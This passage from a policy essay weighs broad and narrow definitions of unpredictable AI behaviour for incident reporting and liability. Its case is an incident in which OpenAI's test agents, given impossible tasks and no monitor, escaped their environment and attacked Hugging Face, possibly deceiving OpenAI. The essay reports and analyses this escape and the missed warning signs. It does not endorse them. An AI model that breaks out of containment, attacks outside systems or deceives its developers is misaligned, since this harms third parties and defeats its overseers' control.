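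The calculation requires an error rate, but the paper defines an unpredictable outcome as one that nobody could have foreseen at deployment, so no vendor can supply a rate for it. People can still apply the standard to the amount of damage a system could do. Removing an agent's permission to delete records has little downside if the agent never needs to delete any, and it helps against every cause of deletion, including causes nobody has thought of. OpenAI could similarly have compared the cost of running its monitors during the July tests with the damage that escaped hacking agents might do.

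Yampolskiy infers from his impossibility proof that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. This would favour limits on development, because no test or insurance policy could provide that guarantee. The inference is hasty because the proof concerns every decision a system makes, while safety depends on outcomes. The conclusion may still be right, because developers have no reliable way to verify what a very capable system is trying to do. A law that restricted only systems that are unpredictable in principle would also not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

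### Blurred causes and convenient excuses

Critics of the broad definition can say that it groups very different causes under one label. If OpenAI had explained the break-in by saying that AI is unpredictable, nobody would have learned that its agents had impossible tasks or that no monitor was watching them. The label can also serve as an excuse, because it makes a company's choices sound like something outside its control. Bonta complains that talk of "rogue" AI has obscured the company's decisions, and Abungu objects more generally that developers choose the designs that make their systems hard to predict.

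In this case the label did not prevent an explanation. OpenAI published its own analysis of the causes, let outside researchers investigate, and wrote that the attack "should never have occurred". But it had strong reasons to do this, because another company had been attacked and the public already knew. A vague explanation might have satisfied everyone if the surprise had stayed inside the company.

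Supporters of the broad definition can reply that people have to record a surprise before they can investigate its cause. METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically, and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious cases. If a log were limited to surprises with a particular cause, companies would have to investigate each surprise before recording it. Such a log would probably have left out the warning signs from May, because nobody yet understood what they meant.

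This reply works if an investigation follows. A team at OpenAI noticed the signs in May, but this did not lead to a sufficient response. The company has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They can apply the rule without deciding whether the cause is a badly specified goal or a conversation between agents.

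### Harms without an owner

Narrow definitions have the opposite weakness, because a harm may fall outside all of them. California's SB 53, for example, may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The attack apparently injured nobody and fell far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe, though lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way the law covers.

Several organisations could also have blamed one another. The benchmark's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. OpenAI had trained the agents and built the environment that failed to contain them, and Hugging Face had security weaknesses of its own. If each were responsible only for the harms it could have foreseen, and each had foreseen only its own part, perhaps nobody would be responsible for the combined result.

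One law does not have to cover everything. Bonta used older, more general laws to demand that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. But this depended on a public official deciding to sue after the event, and perhaps nobody will sue if agents do the same to a small company with little publicity.

A better solution is a law that makes whoever runs a test responsible for any damage outside it, whether or not the damage was foreseeable. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to pay Hugging Face's costs regardless of what it knew in May. Courts could still use foreseeability to decide on penalties.

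People can therefore use a broad definition to decide what to report and a narrow one to decide whom to blame. Using both also tempts people to switch between them when convenient. A company might tell customers that its agents are predictable, meaning that they usually complete their tasks, and tell a court that they are unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have known which server they would attack. In a related allegation, Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control while knowing that its models did not behave predictably.

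Companies could remove much of this temptation by recording their expectations before a test. In June, OpenAI could have recorded its estimate of the probability that any agent would leave the test environment, who made the estimate, and what evidence they used. If the estimate had been 20%, the company could not later have called the escape a complete surprise. If it had been one in a million, investigators could have asked whether the people who made it had heard about the signs in May.
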